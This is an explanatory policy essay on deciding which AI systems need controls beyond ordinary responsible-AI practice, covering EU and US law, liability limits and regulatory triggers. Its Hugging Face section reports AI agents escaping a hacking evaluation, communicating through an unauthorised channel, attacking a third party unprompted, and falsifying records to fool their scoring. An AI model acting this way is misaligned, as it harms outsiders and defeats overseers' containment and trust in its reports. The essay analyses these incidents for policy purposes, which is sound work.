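# Deciding which AI systems need stronger controls than ordinary responsible AI practice

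## What responsible AI practice covers and what stronger controls add

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and company practices that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it applies to AI systems of all kinds. A bank that uses software to score loan applications and a start-up that sells a chatbot are both expected to test the product, document how it works, check whether it treats groups of people fairly, protect personal data, and make sure a person can step in. These duties and habits are usually called responsible AI practice.

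Over the past three years, legislators have begun to add stronger controls for a small number of AI systems. Stronger controls are binding duties or restrictions that go beyond responsible AI practice. The mildest are duties to report to a government, and the harshest are bans and treaty limits. Deciding which systems need stronger controls is hard, partly because people use several overlapping terms for these systems.

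The difference between a model and a system also matters. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training has tuned on data. A system is the product built around a model, including its screens, databases and rules. One general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, may sit inside thousands of systems. A rule written for models can easily miss a problem that arises in the systems, and vice versa.

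### What ordinary practice asks of everyone

The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a standard American reference for responsible AI practice. It is voluntary and applies to organisations of any size in any sector. It divides the work into four functions: govern (set up policies and responsibilities), map (work out where a system will run and whom it could hurt), measure (test the system), and manage (rank the risks and deal with them). The goal is a system that works reliably, endangers nobody, withstands attacks and faults, has someone openly accountable for it, gives results people can understand, protects privacy, and treats people fairly by limiting harmful bias.

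Suppose a forty-person firm makes a tool that ranks job applications. Under "govern", it names someone who is accountable for the tool. Under "map", it notes that applicants neither see the software nor agree to its use. Under "measure", it breaks down the tool's error rates by group, as NIST suggests, and finds that the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men. Under "manage", it retrains the tool, adds a human reviewer or drops the product.

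The framework doesn't give the firm a number for acceptable risk. It "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning how much risk an organisation should be ready to bear in pursuit of its aims. Organisations should first follow existing law and industry rules, and where there are none, define a reasonable tolerance themselves. Choosing metrics and cut-off values also takes human judgement. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an excerpt from the framework, states that the listed actions "do not constitute a checklist". NIST is now revising the framework.

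In one stricter passage, NIST says development and deployment should stop when severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage the risk. But the organisation itself decides whether it has reached that point. The framework provides for no outside check, and its drafters concede that using it won't by itself create the right incentives.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a grouping of mostly rich democracies, works at a higher level of abstraction. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers last revised in May 2024, has five principles:

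- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The OECD principles apply to everyone who builds or runs AI, according to their role. Since the 2024 revision, they also call for ways to override, repair or switch off a system that risks causing undue harm. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions endorse them. They remain non-binding, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *OECD updates AI principles* (2024), and they contain many qualifiers. For example, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety risks, but unless a national law settles what is unreasonable, the developer or user decides.

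This discretion makes sense because an error rate that suits a spam filter would be unacceptable in a tumour detector, and no standards body could set a figure for every product in between. The arrangement looks weaker where the harm is very large and falls on people who had no say. A company can sensibly choose a tolerable rate of lost emails, but it is much less obvious that it should decide alone what chance of helping someone build a biological weapon is tolerable.

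### Five categories that sort by different things

Arguments about which systems need more than ordinary practice tend to use five terms, often as if they meant the same.

| Term | What decides whether something belongs | Where the term lives |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI system | Its use, such as hiring, credit or policing, or its role as a safety part of a product | EU law |
| Dual-use | Whether it has legitimate uses and also uses that could cause serious harm, weapons above all | Export control, and the 2023 US executive order |
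| Frontier model | Whether it is at or near the most capable general-purpose models of its time | US state laws and the industry |
| Systemic risk | Whether it carries large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models | EU law |
| Transformative AI | Whether it would change society or the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution | Research and forecasting |

A CV-screening tool can seriously harm the people it rejects, but it poses no danger of mass casualties, however badly it fails. The European Commission's page on the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk use, alongside exam scoring and credit scoring. The worry is fairness. A rejected applicant can hardly show that the tool treated her unjustly if she can't find out why it reached its decision, and thousands of others could face the same problem if the tool sells well.

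A frontier model can cause harm before anyone has put it to a particular use. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, and that it involved a model OpenAI had not released. A law that classifies systems by use would not have covered that model. Two days after the disclosure, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to third parties, so it might well exclude the breach that prompted it.

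The set of frontier models also changes over time. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, counted seven in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. A model drops off such a list when better ones appear, but it remains just as capable of harm. Sexton also describes a case of dual use, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models were so good at both attacking and defending computer systems that the companies limited access to selected organisations, to speed up security patching. A small specialised program that designs toxic molecules would also be dual-use, even though it isn't at the frontier.

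Unlike the other terms, transformative AI describes an effect on the world. A laboratory can't test a model for that effect as it can for hacking skill, so the term is useful to forecasters but awkward to use in a statute. The closest legislative equivalent is probably the definition of artificial superintelligence in a US House bill of September 2026. As summarised in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the definition covers AI that surpasses human cognition across most fields or can take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity.

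### The two tracks of the EU AI Act

The EU has written two of these categories, high-risk systems and systemic risk, into one statute and given each its own track.

The first track sorts AI systems by use. The Act bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The next category is high-risk systems, which fall into two groups, according to a guide in the National Law Review. Annex I covers AI safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and migration. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops the system and puts its own name on it. These duties include risk management throughout the system's life, audit trails, human oversight and incident reporting. A company that only uses the system has lighter duties, but it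 becomes a provider if it rebrands or substantially modifies the product. Much of this is responsible AI practice made legally binding for certain uses, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The second track covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them adversarially (deliberately try to make them misbehave), report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protection. The Act presumes systemic risk once training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, exceeds 10^25, and the Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities or impact.

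Both tracks can apply to a single product. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* explains that a system built on a general-purpose model may also fall under the high-risk rules, depending on its purpose. If the forty-person firm builds its ranking tool on a large language model, the model's maker is responsible under the second track and the firm under the first.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, previously August 2026 and August 2027, but left the underlying duties unchanged.

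| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans, and a duty to ensure staff understand AI |
| August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material |
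| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI inside the products in Annex I |

The European Commission counts the December 2026 addition as a ninth ban, while Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) counts it as two new bans. The difference in timing between the tracks matters more than the count. Duties on powerful models have applied since August 2025, but the main duties on hiring and lending software do not apply until the end of 2027.

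### The same division in American law

The United States has no single federal AI statute. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) describes a mix of federal executive orders and a growing body of state law. Yet a similar division has emerged between frontier laws and other statutes. Maldonado observes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that frontier laws define catastrophic risk as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Other statutes, such as Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions and the amendments to Illinois's Human Rights Act, cover discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data. Those rules apply according to how people use a system, whatever its size.

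Maldonado thinks it is right to keep frontier rules separate and fears that the frontier category will otherwise become a catch-all. Sexton worries about a similar arrangement because frontier rules do nothing about scams, deepfakes or discrimination by ordinary systems. The two views are compatible as long as legislators also write statutes to cover those harms.

In Europe, the line between responsible AI practice and stronger controls is less clear. Aspen Digital includes fundamental rights among the systemic risks that model providers must assess, but according to Maldonado, the EU's code of practice narrows the list to four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

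### Where the separate category came from

The first official definition of a model that needs special treatment because of what it can do seems to be the "dual-use foundation model" in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023. To qualify, a model had to meet all of these conditions:

- training on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels)
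- at least tens of billions of parameters
- applicability across a wide range of contexts
- high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or the potential for someone to modify it easily to that end

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model with these abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. The definition was based on the model's underlying ability, which is the main difference from rules that start from how a model is used.

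The legal consequence was fairly modest. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) explains that the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring companies to provide ongoing information about such models. The order also introduced a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which state laws later adopted.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. His own order of June 2026, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises, restored a special category under a new name, "covered frontier model", and based it on cyber capabilities alone. Under the text the White House issued, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. Developers may then choose to give the government up to 30 days with a model before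 they share it with other trusted partners. They cannot decline the label itself, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained in remarks to which Breaking Defense (2026) gave coverage.

### The controls, from lightest to heaviest

Once a system falls into the second layer, governments have roughly ten kinds of control to choose from.

1. Registration: a developer tells the state who it is and what it is building. The 2023 order came close, since its reporting duty extended to companies that merely showed an intent to develop a covered model.
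2. Published safety plans: the developer sets out in public how it assesses and limits severe risks. California and New York require transparency reports with risk assessments, as Sexton notes.
3. Incident reports: the developer informs an authority when something goes seriously wrong, a duty in both those states and in the EU.
4. Outside audits: an independent body checks the developer's claims. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would have outside verifiers vet the safety practices of very large developers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.
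5. Security requirements: the developer must protect the model against theft and tampering, as the EU demands for models with systemic risk.
6. Licences: a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. A 2025 Senate bill comes nearest, with compulsory government testing before release, as described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
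7. Suspension orders: an authority halts development or access for a time. Washington has already required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced cyber capabilities, the Congressional Research Service reports, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) proposes provisional orders of 45 days and final ones of 90.
8. Export controls: a state restricts foreign sales of chips or models. US officials had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
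9. Bans: the law forbids a practice or a kind of system, as the EU does with social scoring and as the US superintelligence bill would do.
10. International limits: states bind one another to a common ceiling or prohibition. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers dual-use technologies such as sensors and lasers, is a looser relative.

The ranking is rough because a ban on one narrow practice doesn't affect most developers, while yearly audits would burden every large developer. Several of the American entries are also only bills, and Lau and colleagues report that one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors was still reworking it in November 2026.

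A government should choose from the list of controls last. It first has to establish that ordinary rules leave a gap, since otherwise a stronger control is unnecessary. Then it must decide whether the rule applies to the model, the developer or the use. For rules on models, training compute offers a simple first filter, and tests of dangerous capabilities allow finer distinctions. To interpret the test results, officials have to judge how much harm a system enables beyond what people could already do, and how much of that risk the public should tolerate. They also have to ask whether one state can keep the risk down by acting alone. They can then match a control to the risk and decide who should impose it.

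## Testing whether ordinary rules leave a gap

Stronger controls cost money, slow down useful work and give officials power over what people may build, so a government needs a reason to go beyond responsible AI practice. Ordinary rules mostly let a firm make its own judgements and hold it to account afterwards. That works well when someone can notice a mistake and the harm is small enough to put right and pay for. The tests below identify risks for which it doesn't work.

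### The tests for exceptional treatment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) already provides part of the list, giving four features of the risks for which a company needs a separate, stricter policy. The Forum is an industry body of companies that build the most capable models. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

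The first feature is heightened marginal risk, meaning the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. This excludes a chatbot that only repeats what a search engine would find.

The harm must also be severe and large in scale. Developers have not agreed on a figure, but the Forum suggests tens of billions of dollars of economic damage. It also cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes tens of billions of pounds of damage or more than 1,000 deaths. The harm from a single deepfake scam or one employer's CV-screening tool falls far below these thresholds.

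There also has to be a credible path to the harm. An unlikely event can qualify, but only if someone can describe the steps that lead to it. Developers work out these steps through threat modelling. They might start from an outcome such as a cyber attack that crashes a financial market, work back to the tasks an attacker would need to complete, and check which of those tasks a model could make easier. This feature depends more on judgement than the other three, because developers have little evidence, as the Forum concedes, and each developer judges its own case.

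Finally, the harm must be fast or irreversible, so that people have no time to react once it has begun. Suppose a credit-scoring tool wrongly costs a million people $20,000 each. The $20 billion total is large enough to count as severe, but the errors build up over years, a regulator can spot and stop them, and the lender can repay its victims. Ordinary law can deal with that kind of harm, even if slowly, but not with an engineered virus that is already spreading.

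The Forum was writing for companies deciding how careful to be, so it didn't need to ask who pays if they get it wrong. For a legislator, two more tests matter. One is whether the harm falls on third parties. A business that buys unreliable accounting software can demand a refund or switch to a competitor, so the seller has to worry about losing a customer. People whose water supply fails after an AI-assisted attack never dealt with the developer and may not live in the same country. The other test is whether the developer could pay for the damage. If it could, the threat of lawsuits might be enough to make it careful.

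### Why liability fails for very large harms

Liability law makes whoever causes harm pay for it. A major advantage is that officials don't have to decide in advance which precautions are worthwhile, because a firm that expects to pay for all the damage it does will take any precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents.

This fails when the damage exceeds what the firm owns. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. But the firm can't lose more than the $10 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, which is a hundredth of the expected harm.

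Suppose a safety measure would cost $1 billion and cut the risk in half. It would be worth the cost to society because it would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. But it would save the firm only $50 million, so a firm that considered only its own finances would reject it. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof because a court can't collect more than the firm has.

The usual reply is that stricter liability or compulsory insurance would close the gap. Under strict liability, victims must prove that the firm caused the harm but not that it was careless, so they win more often. Compulsory insurance adds the insurer's money to what the firm can pay. The table shows how each would change the figures if insurers charged exactly the payout they expected.

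| Arrangement | Most that victims could collect | Expected cost to the firm | Value to the firm of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion firm, victims have an even chance of winning in court | $10 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.025 billion |
| $10 billion firm, strict liability, victims always win | $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.05 billion |
| The same firm with $50 billion of compulsory insurance | $60 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.3 billion |
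| $500 billion firm, strict liability | $500 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |

Only the $500 billion firm would pay $1 billion for the safety measure. Strict liability doubles the smaller firm's expected loss but can't raise it further, because the firm has nothing more to lose. Insurance works better, especially if the insurer inspects developers and charges careless ones more. But the insurer would have to price an event that has never happened, and it would be judgment-proof too if it couldn't pay out $1 trillion. Cover for the full $1 trillion would cost at least $10 billion, which is everything the smaller firm has.

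The last row counts against stronger controls, because it suggests that liability works much better on very rich developers. The argument that liability is inadequate is therefore strongest for small and medium-sized firms, and for harms that even the richest company couldn't pay for. Liability also falls short for mass deaths, because no payment can compensate the people killed.

Legislators haven't pushed liability anywhere near these limits. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of the rules on safety plans and incident reports, and private citizens can't sue over a breach (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The maximum penalty for one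 violation is a ten-thousandth of the $10 billion firm's worth. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators traded away liability provisions and weakened the law after the technology industry lobbied them.

### Voluntary practice and the break-in at Hugging Face

Conscience or concern for its reputation may lead a firm to take care even when the law gives it little reason to. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began during one of OpenAI's internal hacking evaluations, is a well-documented test of how much care these motives produce.

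OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company had tried to seal the evaluation off from the internet and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of the evaluation anyway, although nobody had told them to.

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to find out how the evaluation was scoring them.

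| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
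| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flags suspicious activity inside the company |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, informs Hugging Face and goes public |

OpenAI had monitoring tools and people on call. The tools raised an alert two weeks before the worst of the attack, but the people who received it misjudged it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, even though colleagues had seen an agent using it in May. The company admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. On 17 July, OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI,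 independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

The incident doesn't come close to meeting the severity test. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, and OpenAI could surely pay for that damage. But the incident is relevant to the other tests. Hugging Face was a third party with no part in the evaluation. The agents did most of the damage in about three days, and OpenAI took nearly another week to notice. The idea that a model could attack outsiders without instructions is also harder to dismiss as speculation now.

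Incidents like this have happened at several companies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their own models hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major developers.

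Voluntary practice deserves some credit for what happened next. OpenAI disclosed the incident within a day or so of making the connection, restricted access to the model responsible, delayed some training and called the incident a "warning shot". It also gave outside researchers more than a thousand unredacted records of what individual agents had done, and invited them back twice when they asked for more. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

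But OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later breach of its own systems and its handling of the affair, and it could redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to those conclusions except where they noted it. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their drafting decisions. A commenter on a LessWrong posting of the report argued that the law should require developers to open themselves to investigation after serious incidents, as happens with American transport accidents.

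Paid evaluators have a more obvious conflict of interest. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan points out that these evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess.

California's reporting duty would probably have made little difference. It gives developers 15 days from the discovery of an incident, and OpenAI disclosed this one much faster. The duty might not have applied anyway, since SB 53 covers a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around safety controls. Some agents did falsify parts of their own records, but they did so to fool the scoring system, so it is arguable whether the clause applies. The crucial failure came earlier, when staff saw the warning signs and let the work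 continue. A rule aimed at that failure would have to set standards for containment, or give an outsider access to the alerts and the power to stop a test.

### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

The best-known opposition to exceptional treatment comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people learned to manage them. They call for resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, and reject what they call nonproliferation, which includes licences to build powerful models, export controls, and bans on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

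Narayanan and Kapoor object partly on practical grounds. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training keeps getting cheaper, so a government would need ever harsher measures to keep the technology in a few hands. If it succeeded, thousands of products would depend on a few models and share their flaws, much as computers running Microsoft Windows shared the flaws that worms exploited in the 2000s. And if a restricted model leaked, a society that had relied on the restriction would have few other defences. They would rather place defences at the steps an attacker can't avoid. A would-be bioterrorist needs materials and laboratory equipment whether or not a chatbot helps, so they want governments to control those.

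They also question the evidence. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They call a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) a speculative risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

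The Hugging Face break-in weakens one of their premises. They expect risks to come mainly from deploying AI, and they argue that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. Here the harm came during testing, from a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. That doesn't refute their wider view, since Hugging Face survived and the damage was modest.

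Slow adoption doesn't offer much protection against attackers either, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, even if a hospital may take ten years to reorganise around AI. The essay replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who shares their view of AI's effect on jobs but thinks its dangers are abnormal because even developers can't foresee what new models will be able to do. The disagreement is therefore about whether attackers or defenders gain more from each advance. Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about defenders, who have long used automated tools to find flaws in their own software.

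*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes the related criticism that AI's effects may not stay gradual even if they are gradual at first. It still says Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because slowing down defenders would be especially dangerous if AI is abnormal.

Resilience requires legislatures to fund it and many agencies to work together, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is not good at this. They also concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, although they think open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Those months would help little unless hospitals and power companies used them to fix their systems.

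The two sides partly agree. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, some of which are stronger controls in the sense used here. They are more resistant to measures that aim to prevent harm nobody has demonstrated, restrict people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypass the normal legislative process. They cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which it eventually abandoned and which could have held back online banking. Their argument is strongest as a case for requiring more evidence before a state imposes licences or bans, and it doesn't justify leaving developers without any oversight.

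### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Another objection is that work on imagined disasters takes time away from helping people whom AI is hurting now. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, inequality and surveillance matter far more than catastrophe. The people these harms already affect often have little political influence.

The tests above exclude most of these harms from exceptional treatment, leaving them to other statutes, such as those on discrimination and automated decisions. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, similarly says that the case for treating AI as normal technology doesn't extend to laws against existing harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. Someone can consistently oppose licences for frontier models and support strict rules on hiring software, or the other way round.

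California has pursued both. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists state laws on companion chatbots, privacy, deepfakes, fraud and workers alongside those on frontier models. A new registry covers auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law generally, so people trained to audit one kind of system may help with the other.

The objectors have a better example in the EU, which put its duties for powerful models into force before its rules for hiring and lending software. The timetable doesn't prove that fear of catastrophe delayed the hiring and lending rules. Still, regulators have limited staff, so a legislature that creates a special regime for a few models should fund it separately rather than take staff away from investigating discrimination.

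### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Even a legislator who accepts the tests has to decide when to act on them. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), calls this the evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. In its analysis of SB 53, California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded critics' arguments that the evidence was still too thin to justify regulation and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation.

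The answer depends on the control. As a rough example, suppose there may be a 1% yearly risk of $1 trillion in damage, but officials aren't sure the risk exists. A licensing scheme that costs $2 billion a year and halves the risk would save $5 billion a year on average if the risk is real, so it is worth having only if officials think there is at least a 40% chance that it is. A reporting duty that costs $50 million a year and reduces the risk by a twentieth would save $500 million, so it is worth having at a 10% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can put an honest figure on those chances. That is a fair criticism of the precise numbers, but cheap controls are still easier to justify under doubt than expensive ones.

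Reporting also produces evidence that legislators lack. Singer and colleagues present SB 53 as an attempt to escape the dilemma this way. Under the law, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state gains powers to check their claims. The idea first appeared in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), under the motto "trust but verify". Singer and colleagues don't expect the law to be enough on its own, and they want California to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure it learns of serious incidents.

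The weakness of this approach is that the evidence can come from a disaster. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency and verification may be too slow, and that a federal law should also give officials emergency powers. An agency that learns a catastrophe is imminent needs the authority to act that day.

California is now moving in that direction. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom published proposals for state-set safety standards, compulsory outside testing and emergency shutdown orders. SB 53 had been in effect for less than a year, and models had escaped their test environments in dozens of incidents. The proposals would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The shutdown and testing proposals respond to problems that have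 already occurred. Recursive self-improvement has no comparable record of harm yet, so the case for a cap has to rest on how fast the process might run and whether anyone could reverse it.

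## Choosing what the rule applies to: the model, the developer or the use

Once a government has found a gap, it has to specify who or what the new rule covers. A rule can apply to models with certain features, the companies that develop them, particular uses of AI, or the chips and data centres that training depends on. The condition that brings someone or something under a rule is its trigger. The trigger determines who pays for compliance and which harms the rule does not cover, however strict its duties are.

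### Rules on models

A rule on models covers anyone who trains a model with a stated property, usually a large amount of training compute. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives practical reasons for this choice. Officials can define, measure and verify compute fairly easily. The largest training runs also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so the rule exempts small developers. The developer bears the cost of compliance, businesses that use the model have nothing to file, and the rule can apply before the model has any customers.

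The rule would miss dangers that arise when models work together, even if compute perfectly predicted what each model can do alone. If a developer trained ten models with 2 × 10^25 operations each and ran them as a team that splits up long tasks, their combined training compute would be 2 × 10^26 operations. That is twice the threshold in American state laws, but each model would be at only a fifth of it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a developer with one model that is a highly capable autonomous agent but has no secret knowledge about biological threats, and another that is much weaker but has that knowledge. The two might be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone.

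Some risks come from a developer's conduct rather than a model's properties. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Under a rule on models, officials must also decide when a changed model counts as a new one. That is awkward because developers constantly combine models, give them new tools and fine-tune them (train them further for some purpose).

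A legislature could base a law on dangerous abilities instead of compute. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

### Rules on uses

Supporters of regulating only uses argue that the harm depends on what a system is used for. The same language model can write a birthday poem or reject a job applicant, and only the second use can deprive someone of a job. They want developers to be free to experiment without licences or technical standards. A rule on hiring software can also cover a simple statistical program that does the same damage as a frontier model. Some harmful uses, such as identity fraud, are already illegal with or without AI.

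But the cost falls on many more organisations. In a made-up example, if 20,000 companies each spent $10,000 assessing their AI tools, the total would be $200 million, twice what ten frontier developers would spend on safety at $10 million each.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered seriously until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and larger business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs or to services such as banking. The bill defined a "decision" so broadly that small steps towards the final decision might have counted. An employer could have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on a social network whose algorithm chose who saw the ad.

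This example mostly shows the danger of loose drafting. A statute could cover only software that ranks or rejects applicants, but it would then miss an algorithm that never showed older workers the job advertisement.

A more serious problem for catastrophic risk is that use rules can apply too late, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A model might learn to deceive its developer during training, before there is any use to regulate, and a customer who buys it later is unlikely to notice. A use rule can cover what a developer does with its own model, such as trading on financial markets, but only if legislators predicted that use, and even developers find it hard to predict the uses of a general-purpose model. Use rules therefore work best for harms that the user causes and can prevent, such as a biased lending decision.

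### Rules on developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rule to the company, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their sample clause covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. The law can then address all of a covered company's risky activities, including its security and staff vetting.

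Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it as a product. But a sound financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail, which is one reason American law often regulates financial firms as institutions. If an AI developer uses a misaligned model to train new models or monitor its security, for example, the problem can spread to everything else the developer runs.

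This approach also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. The rule could require a developer to report regularly on any major new abilities it has found in its systems, including those still in training. Between reports, the developer would disclose any decision likely to produce a large gain in ability. The rule would apply to the five to ten American companies at the frontier, and a high spending threshold would exempt start-ups. Legislators would also probably need to update the threshold less often, because company finances change more slowly than training methods.

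One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry.

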